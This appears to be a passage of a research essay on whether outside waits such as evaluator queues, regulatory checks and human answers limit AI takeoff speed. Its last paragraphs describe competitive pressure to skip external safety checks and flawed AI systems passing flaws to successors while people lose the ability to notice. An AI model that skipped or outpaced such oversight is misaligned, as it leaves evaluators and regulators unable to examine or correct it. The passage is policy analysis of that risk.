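The best argument that outside waits will limit takeoff speed is that even short waits matter when progress is fast enough. At a multiplier of 2,000, a year's worth of progress takes about four hours, so waiting a few hours for one person's answer would slow it noticeably. To avoid such slowdowns, AI would have to eliminate or shorten nearly every wait of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of. The AI Futures team has spent years on this subject and still overlooked the time it takes to retrain a model.

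Fast AI progress could also create new waits. The team assumes that AI develops as quickly as technology allows, so its forecasts exclude government action to slow it down. But many people want governments to act. Chan and colleagues recommend considering mandatory reports on automated AI research and independent evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, one of their co-authors, wants outsiders to enforce safety rules. A government that saw ten years of progress in one year would have a strong reason to demand a pause between models.

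If AI companies built models ten times as often, outside evaluators' queues would grow unless the evaluators had more staff or better tools. Each evaluation would then take longer, while the work between evaluations disappeared.

### How companies could avoid or shorten the waits

The opposite argument is that current waits depend on current methods, which could change. Companies put up with a six-week wait when the rest of the project takes a year, but they would try much harder to avoid it if the rest took a day. Forethought makes this point about computing power. Researchers need only one good route to progress, so they can abandon the routes with the worst bottlenecks. An AI that would have to wait for human graders in law might first improve at programming, where tests give an answer in seconds, and those skills might then carry over to law.

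Simulation can replace some questions and let a company work ahead on others. Suppose a project needs ten answers from an outside party, one after another, each answer takes a week, and the work in between is instant. If the company waits for each answer before sending the next submission, the project takes ten weeks. But if an AI model can predict the answers, the company can send all ten submissions on the first day, each based on the predicted answers to the earlier ones. Each wrong prediction about the first nine answers adds a week, because the company has to redo and resend the submissions that relied on it.

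| Share of answers predicted correctly | Average total wait |
|---|---|
| No predictions | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 5.5 weeks |
| 90% | 1.9 weeks |
| 99% | 1.1 weeks |

If predictions are 90% accurate, the project goes about five times faster, although no one answers any sooner. But the outside party has to read submissions that turn out to be useless, which could lengthen its queue. Predictions are also least reliable for original work, where the answer matters most. The project still can't take less than one week, because the company has to wait for the last real answer.

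To go below that, the outside party has to speed up too. AI could act for it by reading a file, checking the calculations and writing a reply within minutes. Suppliers have a good reason to allow this for price quotes, because the fastest supplier may win the order. Drug companies and hospitals could let AI systems negotiate most of their trial contracts. Regulators gain less from speed and risk more from a mistake, so they will probably keep a person in charge for longer, and that person could still become the bottleneck, as in code review.

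Competition gives companies a reason to do all this, but also to skip checks. If an outside test is voluntary and takes 11 weeks, a company that skips it gains 11 weeks on a rival that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure when they compete with other countries. Waiving a check can be sensible. It was for some of the home appraisals that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dropped, because they had millions of past loans to learn from and a bad estimate costs them at most part of one loan.

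Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that design their successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed system could pass its flaws on to the next one while people become less able to notice. A company that skipped outside checks during a takeoff might avoid the waits and keep working 250 times as fast. But every 35 hours it would add a year's worth of changes that no outsider had examined.
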